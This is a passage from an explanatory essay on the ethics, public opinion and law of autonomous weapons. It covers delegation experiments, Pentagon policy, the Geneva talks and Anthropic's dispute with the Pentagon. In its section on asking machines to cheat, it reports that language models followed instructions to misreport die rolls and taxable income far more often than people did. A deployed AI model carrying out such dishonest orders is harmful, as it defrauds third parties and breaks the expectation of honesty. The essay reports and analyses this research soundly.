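This is thin evidence for such a strange effect. Each version had only about 43 people, and the drop in blame for a robot that did not know of the danger could have been due to chance. The volunteers also answered before chatbots were common. More recent work has not settled whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) calls the existing findings inconsistent. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous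 Driving Dilemmas* (2025), people saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI.

People's judgments about robots help predict whom the farmer's family would accuse. They don't establish whether a robot really knows anything or deserves blame, since people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.

### What changes people's minds about autonomous weapons

An Ipsos poll found that about 61 per cent of respondents across many countries opposed autonomous weapons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 per cent of opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with varying amounts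 of human control. Killing without human control had the least support in every country, though people were fairly open to the other uses.

Political scientists disagree about how to interpret such polls. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that opposition weakened when people read about situations in which autonomous weapons worked better than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz replied, in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that a plain poll mixes up people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons, since a pacifist would oppose a piloted drone as well as a killer robot.

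It is better to make people choose between a piloted drone and an autonomous one. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, told 999 Americans about a commander who was about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. He could use a drone with a human pilot or one that picked its own targets. Some participants read nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Others read that the risk was the same for both drones, or that it was somewhat or much higher for the piloted one.

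Only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone when given no information about risk. The reported odds ratios imply that this share rose to roughly 13 per cent when the risks were equal, 61 per cent when the piloted drone was somewhat riskier, and 66 per cent when it was much riskier. The last rise could be due to chance. A separate group of 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one 37 per cent, so part of the original aversion came from expecting mistakes.

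The equal-risk group comes closest to testing whether people object to a machine's choice in itself. Almost nine in ten still wanted the pilot. Some may not have believed the figures, but others probably thought it was worse for a machine to choose. If so, most gave this little weight, since a modest difference in accuracy was enough for a majority to choose the drone. About a third still wanted the pilot even when the drone was much safer. They may agree with Heyns that saving lives cannot justify letting a machine choose, or they may distrust the army's statistics.

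Accountability made no detectable difference. One group also read that officers would be held to account for unlawful deaths, but its members were no keener on the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than the others to reject it. One sentence about officers may have been too little to reassure anybody. But the volunteers rarely mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice, so Sparrow's argument does not seem to be what ordinary people have in mind.

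*Algorithmic Aversion* reports limited evidence that people who care more about human dignity are more opposed to autonomous weapons. Its measure of concern for dignity is flawed because it includes agreement that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, which is nearly the same as opposing the weapons. It also includes a question about automated executions, where the prisoner poses no threat at the time.

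These findings also hold outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentification affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made little difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

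Public opinion doesn't make delegation right or wrong, but it does bear directly on Sparrow's argument from convention, that sending a killer robot is an insult because people see it as one. Few people would accept the mutilation of enemy corpses because it made a raid slightly safer for civilians. Yet many of the volunteers changed their minds about autonomous drones for about that reason. This suggests that the convention is weak, at least among people who are only imagining the strike.

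### Do people escape blame by using a machine?

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff warn that people can use machines as "moral proxies", to disguise or carry out acts they would rather not be seen doing. This could happen if people judge someone less harshly when that person's machine did the damage.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another person for some, and for others a program that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decider's earnings by up to 40 units, worth four euros. The table gives the average rewards after a failure.

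| Decider's choice | When the agent was a person | When the agent was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Used their own answers | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Delegated | 8.26 | 12.96 |

People who failed after delegating to a machine earned about 4.4 units more than people who failed by themselves. If delegation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. When people delegated to a human agent, the gap was under one unit, which could easily be chance.

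Feier and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. They measured how others treated the delegator, not how guilty the delegator felt. They also tested the two gaps separately, and one result can pass a statistical test while another fails it even if the two barely differ. The difference between the gaps is about 3.5 units, or 35 cents. In an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, from 2018, observers instead gave smaller rewards to people who had chosen a machine over a human. Feier and colleagues call for replications.

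*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a much larger study, measured what the delegators felt. Its two experiments offered 5,639 people a choice between charities. By default, five dollars would buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead direct seven dollars to vitamin A for seven children. They could also let another participant or an AI choose, but then they would never learn the result. In most versions, the charity actually received the money for one participant in ten.

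In the first experiment, 17 per cent of people delegated when an AI was available and 6.75 per cent when a person was. In larger German and American samples, 27.8 per cent delegated when an AI was available and 18.3 per cent when a person was. Feier and colleagues had found no significant difference in how often people delegated, but 56 per cent of their participants used the machine and 46 per cent the human. That gap is also about ten points, so their sample may have been too small to confirm it.

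People who delegated rated their own responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and about another quarter of a point lower if they had delegated to an AI. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating weakens people's sense of responsibility or people who feel less responsible are more willing to delegate.

Their other evidence avoids this problem, because they randomly assigned people to a real or a hypothetical choice. When the money was real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7 to 15.9. People offered the AI also rated its ability slightly higher when the choice was real (2.81 out of 5, up from 2.63), although they had learned nothing more about it. Hüholt and Szech think these people talked themselves into trusting the machine to avoid an unpleasant decision. An officer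 who finds it hard to weigh a farmer's life might be similarly tempted to believe that her drone is good at it.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied acts that people know to be wrong. In the simplest of their thirteen experiments, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and the biggest possible lie earned 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to report them.

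| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine an exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without stating it. That would matter for weapons, because an officer can tell a drone to "stop the shelling" without deciding how much harm to bystanders like the farmer she will accept. She would have to decide that if she wrote a rule for bystanders.

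The percentages exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who turned the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But the main finding also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals that people or their machines reported.

In a follow-up experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the model for more cheating than the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people meant the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings and the human 85.0 per cent, a small difference.

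The requests made to human and machine agents differed much less than the agents' responses did. Across the two tasks, people obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying paid better, so some of them evidently minded cheating. Language models obeyed about 60 per cent of these instructions in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best at the end of the user's own instructions, while vaguer reminders about honesty often failed. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result illustrates how a machine that follows orders many people would refuse can increase wrongdoing, even if the people giving the orders are no worse than before.

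Soldiers who refuse criminal orders can restrain a government in the same way. But we can't estimate from the experiment how often soldiers would refuse, because a soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, while a volunteer who refused to lie about a die roll lost a few cents.

Other games give mixed results. In a game described in NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who let an AI help divide money gave the recipient less. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference can't be explained by meaner people choosing to use it. By contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that players' payoffs did not fall when they could secretly delegate to a language model. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022),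 delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Perhaps choosing a policy in advance stops players from retaliating against one another. An officer who sets her drone's rules before combat could benefit in the same way.

### A robot's advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had volunteers run simulated drone strikes after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, a volunteer saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to say from memory which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The volunteer could then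 change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 volunteers) and 67 per cent of the time in the second (423 volunteers). In the first, 72 per cent of initial answers were right, but only 54 per cent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. It made little difference whether the robot looked human or was physically in the room.

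The word "overtrust" in the title is a little unfair to the volunteers. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to follow an adviser you think is better at the task. Holbrook and colleagues didn't test a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger. The volunteers showed some reluctance to kill, since they were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the target as civilian.

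People may be more sceptical in a military setting, at least in what they say. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of ethical military decisions in which some participants had a robot adviser and others a human one. Those with the robot often doubted that it understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. A project published by the Australian Army Research Centre studied people's behaviour in realistic simulations of lethal force and found that they may not always give weight to an AI's advice.

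But people can distrust a machine and still be influenced by it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators weighing the presence of enemies against the danger to civilians. Advice from an aggressive or a cautious AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them. However, an indirect measure of how much they felt in control of what happened rose in the difficult cases. So the cadets may still have felt that they were acting, even though they reported feeling less responsible.

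### From volunteers to commanders

If delegation makes officers feel less responsible, more people could die, because officers might check the valley less carefully before a launch or launch more often. Suppose, as before, that piloted strikes kill a bystander ten times in a hundred and autonomous ones four times. Then 250 autonomous strikes would kill ten bystanders, as many as 100 piloted strikes. If having the drones led officers to order more than two and a half times as many strikes, and the extra strikes achieved nothing, more bystanders would die than before.

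Someone like Heller, who judges weapons by their results, has to count these deaths. A machine's inability to feel reluctance would then matter even if it had no duty to feel it, because some of the restraint in a human army comes from people who are troubled by what they are doing. This is still an objection to the effects of delegation, so it would no longer apply if an army found another way to keep its officers careful.

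The experiments make such effects plausible for commanders but don't show how large they are. Commanders already delegate killing to other people, so the important comparison is between sending a machine and sending a soldier. Köbis and colleagues found little difference between what people asked of a machine and of another person, while Hüholt and Szech found that people handed decisions to an AI more readily than to a person. Most of the volunteers were anonymous and playing for small sums, or deciding about strikes that would never happen. An officer may be more careful than they were because of her training, her superiors and perhaps the prospect of a court, or less careful because of deadlines, exhaustion and hundreds of targets.

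The military studies come closest to her situation, but they concern advice, and her weapon will choose its target without her approval. Researchers could run a more direct test by randomly assigning officers to launch either piloted or autonomous drones in a realistic exercise. They could then count how many launches each group ordered and how long each spent looking for a farmer in the barn.

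## What do the arguments imply for law and policy?

Governments are writing rules for autonomous weapons while philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with them, and the philosophers' arguments support different rules. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill, a treaty should forbid this even when the machine would choose well. If the problem is that nobody is accountable for the farmer's death, an army can make someone accountable and keep using its drones.

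### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots both want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict most of those that target objects, according to Anews, including its report on the ICRC's statement. The ICRC would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and the coalition would ban those that people cannot meaningfully control.

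A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would fit Heyns's view that machines should have no power over life and death. It would also fit the view of Purves and colleagues that whoever decides to kill must act for the right reasons. Neither objection depends on accuracy, so both would support banning even an autonomous drone that never made a mistake.

But the ban does not exactly match these arguments. Suppose the treaty is in force and the officer programs her drone to look for mortars. It finds the one in the farmyard and kills the three men loading it. She has arguably complied, because the drone targeted a mortar. Yet a machine determined that these three men would die, and Heyns would presumably object just as much as if the drone had searched for the men themselves. A treaty based on his argument would have to forbid any autonomous attack that was likely to kill someone, including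 most attacks on tanks, trucks and crewed aircraft, though it could still allow a ship's gun to shoot down missiles.

The narrower ban has practical advantages. A machine can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a spade, and soldiers can save themselves by abandoning a tank. If drones got better at recognising people and surrender, these reasons would weaken, so a treaty based on them should set a date for reviewing the ban, though Heyns would not want one.

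Purves and colleagues offer only a pro tanto reason against letting machines make the choice, which the lives that machines save could outweigh. On the invented figures for pilots and drones, a ban would lead to six more innocent deaths per hundred strikes, if the army would make the strikes anyway. Someone who thinks that preventing those deaths would, in principle, justify using the machines might still support a ban without exceptions, because the army that wants to use a weapon usually also counts its mistakes and might exaggerate its accuracy.

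### Someone to answer for each launch

Sparrow's argument about responsibility also led him to reject weapons that choose whom to kill. But if the goal is to hold someone responsible for a wrongful death and compensate the victim's family, rules less drastic than a ban would be enough. A law could require armies to name an officer responsible for every launch, keep each weapon's records for investigators, and compensate victims' families without making them prove fault. It could also make commanders liable for negligence with these weapons, as they already are for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes.

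In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with several provisions of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and that operators would need a way to intervene or end an attack. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses, which an investigator could use to discover that the drone had twice confused drainpipes with mortars before it killed the farmer.

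The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. This is consistent: someone who objects to autonomous weapons only because nobody is accountable for the deaths has no reason to want fewer of them once a person is held accountable.

Records and compensation help only people who can obtain them. A family in enemy territory may not know whose drone killed their son, and may have no court that will hear them. To help such a family, a compensation scheme would have to accept claims from foreigners, and the army would have to investigate deaths that nobody had reported to it.

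### Testing weapons against soldiers

Heller would let an army use an autonomous weapon wherever the weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as real soldiers do. This standard would require testing weapons and certifying them for specific uses. A government might certify a weapon for attacking ships but not for fighting in a city, where Heller thinks machines may never do better than people.

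The tests would need many trials. If a drone makes a wrongful attack in a fraction *p* of encounters, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance falls below 5 per cent only after 299 trials (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials must also resemble the places where the army will use the drone, since 3,000 clean runs in a desert are poor evidence of how it will perform in a farmyard. Testers would have to repeat many of the trials after a major software update.

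A certifier would also need to know how often soldiers carry out wrongful attacks, and nobody has a reliable figure. Bo doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors, and if Bo is right, comparing machines with soldiers is even harder.

The Senate committee would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

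Certification would not reassure people who value soldiers' ability to refuse criminal orders, because a government could change a drone's rules after the drone had passed every test. That worry supports limits on who may own such weapons, how many they may have, and whether police may use them.

### What counts as meaningful human control?

Many critics want people to keep *meaningful human control* over weapons, roughly enough control for the attacks to count as their own acts. The phrase has no agreed definition, which is probably part of its appeal, because people who object to autonomous weapons for different reasons can all support it.

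The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements for human control of weapons. With a human "in the loop", a weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself, but an operator monitors it and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation, though people can limit in advance where, when and what the weapon attacks.

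These arrangements satisfy different critics.

| What a critic may want | A person approves each strike | A person supervises and can stop it | A person sets limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who decides that this man may die | Yes, if she has time to think | Doubtful | No |
| A chance for someone to spare him | Yes | Only if she notices in time | Only through a rule written beforehand |
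| Someone who can answer for his death | Yes, if she had enough information | Yes, if she could really have stopped it | Yes, if she could foresee what the weapon would do |
| Fewer wrongful deaths | Only if she corrects more errors than she adds | Only if she stops more bad attacks than good ones | Depends on the weapon and the limits |

The arguments of Heyns, Eggert and Leveringhaus give the strongest support for requiring a person to approve each strike. If the officer sees the farmyard on a screen, she can weigh the farmer's life herself and hold fire if a man runs out holding up his trousers. But requiring approval everywhere would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without it. Approval also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

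On any of these arguments, an operator's approval of a strike is worth little if he has forty-five seconds per target and sees only the software's summary. A law requiring human approval could also set a minimum time for each decision and require that the operator see the images behind the recommendation. Otherwise, an army could comply by paying someone to press a button, and then blame him when a strike went wrong.

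Supervision works well when attacks are few and mistakes are easy to see. A ship's officer, for example, can switch off the Phalanx if an airliner strays into range. Supervision becomes much harder when one person has to watch many attacks. Suppose an operator supervises thirty drones, each attacking six times an hour and showing her its target for ten seconds before firing. That makes 180 attacks an hour, or one every twenty seconds on average. If the attacks come at random, about 63 per cent (1 − e⁻¹) of them will overlap with at least one other, so she will often have to choose which one to look at.

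Even a supervisor with time to examine the target decides only whether to interrupt the attack, while a pilot decides whether to carry it out. If the supervisor does nothing, the target dies. Someone who thinks a person must *decide* that the target may die could reasonably say that failing to stop a machine does not meet that requirement.

Limits set in advance address the concerns of people who care mainly about responsibility. The officer chooses the valley, the hour, the kind of target and how long the drone may search, and she can explain these choices afterwards. If she can foresee what the drone will do within those limits, it extends her will in Wood's sense. But the limits don't address the objection that each soldier is entitled to have a person consider whether to spare him.

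A state could combine these arrangements by relying on limits alone for attacks on missiles and empty vehicles, and requiring a person's approval whenever an attack is likely to kill someone. That would answer most of the objection from dignity and still let the ship defend itself against missiles. But it would also prohibit the officer's drone from attacking the mortar on its own, so the shelling would continue when the enemy jammed her radio link.

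### Two more years in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate similar rules for autonomous weapons. A bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. More than a hundred states had been pushing for a new law. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and an all-night session that ended on 21 November failed to overcome Russia's objections.

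Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should bind states. Until then, the existing law of war still applies.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. One of its reasons for wanting one is that people who cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do may be unable to protect civilians as the law requires, which supports its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Its demand for a direct link between the attacker's intention and the outcome could also support a ban on weapons that target people, even accurate ones.

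In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations. Supporters of a treaty give several moral reasons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and Stop Killer Robots said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the weapons would have difficulty recognising civilians, that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did, and that biased software could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

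Most of these reasons concern error or accountability, although Human Rights Watch has also appealed to dignity. If the treaty's supporters defend a permanent ban only by pointing to civilian deaths, a state with very accurate drones could argue in ten years that the reason for the ban no longer applies.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited by Yeni Safak. Accounts of the conference do not report a moral argument from either government. Anews explains that some governments think the existing law of war is adequate, and there is a moral case for that view. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, so banning a drone that obeys it better than soldiers do could lead to more innocent deaths. But this is an argument against a ban, and a binding treaty could instead require states to test their weapons and publish the results.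 Anyone who defends these weapons as more accurate should welcome that requirement.

Supporters of a treaty could also go to the UN General Assembly, where Russia could not block a vote by itself. They would probably get a treaty faster there, but the countries with the largest arsenals of autonomous weapons might never join it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

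According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's standard requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate without a person approving each strike. The officer could meet the standard by studying the valley, concluding that she can lawfully attack any mortar in it, and launching the drone with appropriate care. The standard requires less than many campaigners mean by meaningful human control. The word "appropriate" also gives the Pentagon a good deal of discretion, and the Arms Control Association says that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

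The directive is more exact about procedure. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. A weapon may need both approvals again if developers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets.

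Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. Critics who worry about dignity would also treat a gun that shoots at missiles more leniently than a drone that targets people. But the Pentagon may have made the exception only to avoid delaying weapons that protect its own troops.

Together with limits set in advance, the directive comes close to what Heller's argument requires. It requires that a weapon work as its commander intends, but Heller would also compare the weapon with soldiers. The directive does nothing to meet Heyns's objection, because it allows an army that completes the tests and gets the approvals to send out a drone to find and kill people.

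### Has the Pentagon dropped the standard?

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for military AI. Human Rights Watch wrote that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

The memo's tone differs from the directive's. It opens with a heading about accelerating "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). A later section is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that section, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause prevents companies from adding their own restrictions, but it does not change what the directive requires of the Pentagon.

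Later evidence also counts against Human Rights Watch's reading. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current in April, as did a Bloomberg report in June, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The memo therefore seems to have left the formal standard in place, though Human Rights Watch may be right about the direction of policy.

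The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which officials approved in April but did not publish, says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to The Straits Times. It says that relying on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It also holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use. This makes a commander answerable for a strike, but doesn't ensure that she had the time or information to judge it.

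In early June President Trump told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within ninety days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This is a sensible way to keep a drone from acting against orders, but it would not stop one from carrying out a criminal order that a soldier might have refused.

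The deadline passed in early September, and no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. Congress should hear of any change even if it isn't published, because American law requires the secretary to notify its defence committees within thirty days. The Senate committee's draft would write the requirement for human judgment into law, so that no secretary could drop it alone. Meanwhile, Hegseth has announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

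### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

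Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability and oversight in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

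Nothing in this implies that a machine wrongs a soldier by choosing to kill him. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance is different. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and more accurate software would not change that. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. Amodei's statement doesn't go that far, since it leaves open the use of fully autonomous weapons once they are reliable and have proper safeguards.

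Amodei also worries about power, and in a January essay he called for "bright red lines" around surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Better engineering would not remove this danger and could increase it, because a repressive government with reliable drones would need fewer people willing to shoot at a crowd. But this is an objection to what governments might do with the weapons. Amodei's position on the killing itself is close to Heller's, because both would allow a machine to choose its targets once it performed well enough.

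The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use Claude in the ways Anthropic feared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. He must have been using the term "autonomous weapons" more narrowly than the Pentagon's own definition, which includes the Phalanx. In a meeting with the company, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but objected to its setting the limits, saying that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. Amodei accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, but he did not think this obliged Anthropic to supply a product it considered unsafe for the purpose.

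When Anthropic held out, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect the government from sabotage. The company sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and that the company did not meet the definition of a risk in the law at issue in that case.

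On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked in October for the full court to rehear the case, and that the government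 opposed this on 18 November.

The courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, so their rulings don't change whether autonomous weapons are permissible. But the case does show that a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its restrictions or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. After the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms, it quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch. Under contracts with that clause, the Pentagon may use these models for anything the law does not forbid, and no law yet prohibits a machine from choosing whom to kill.
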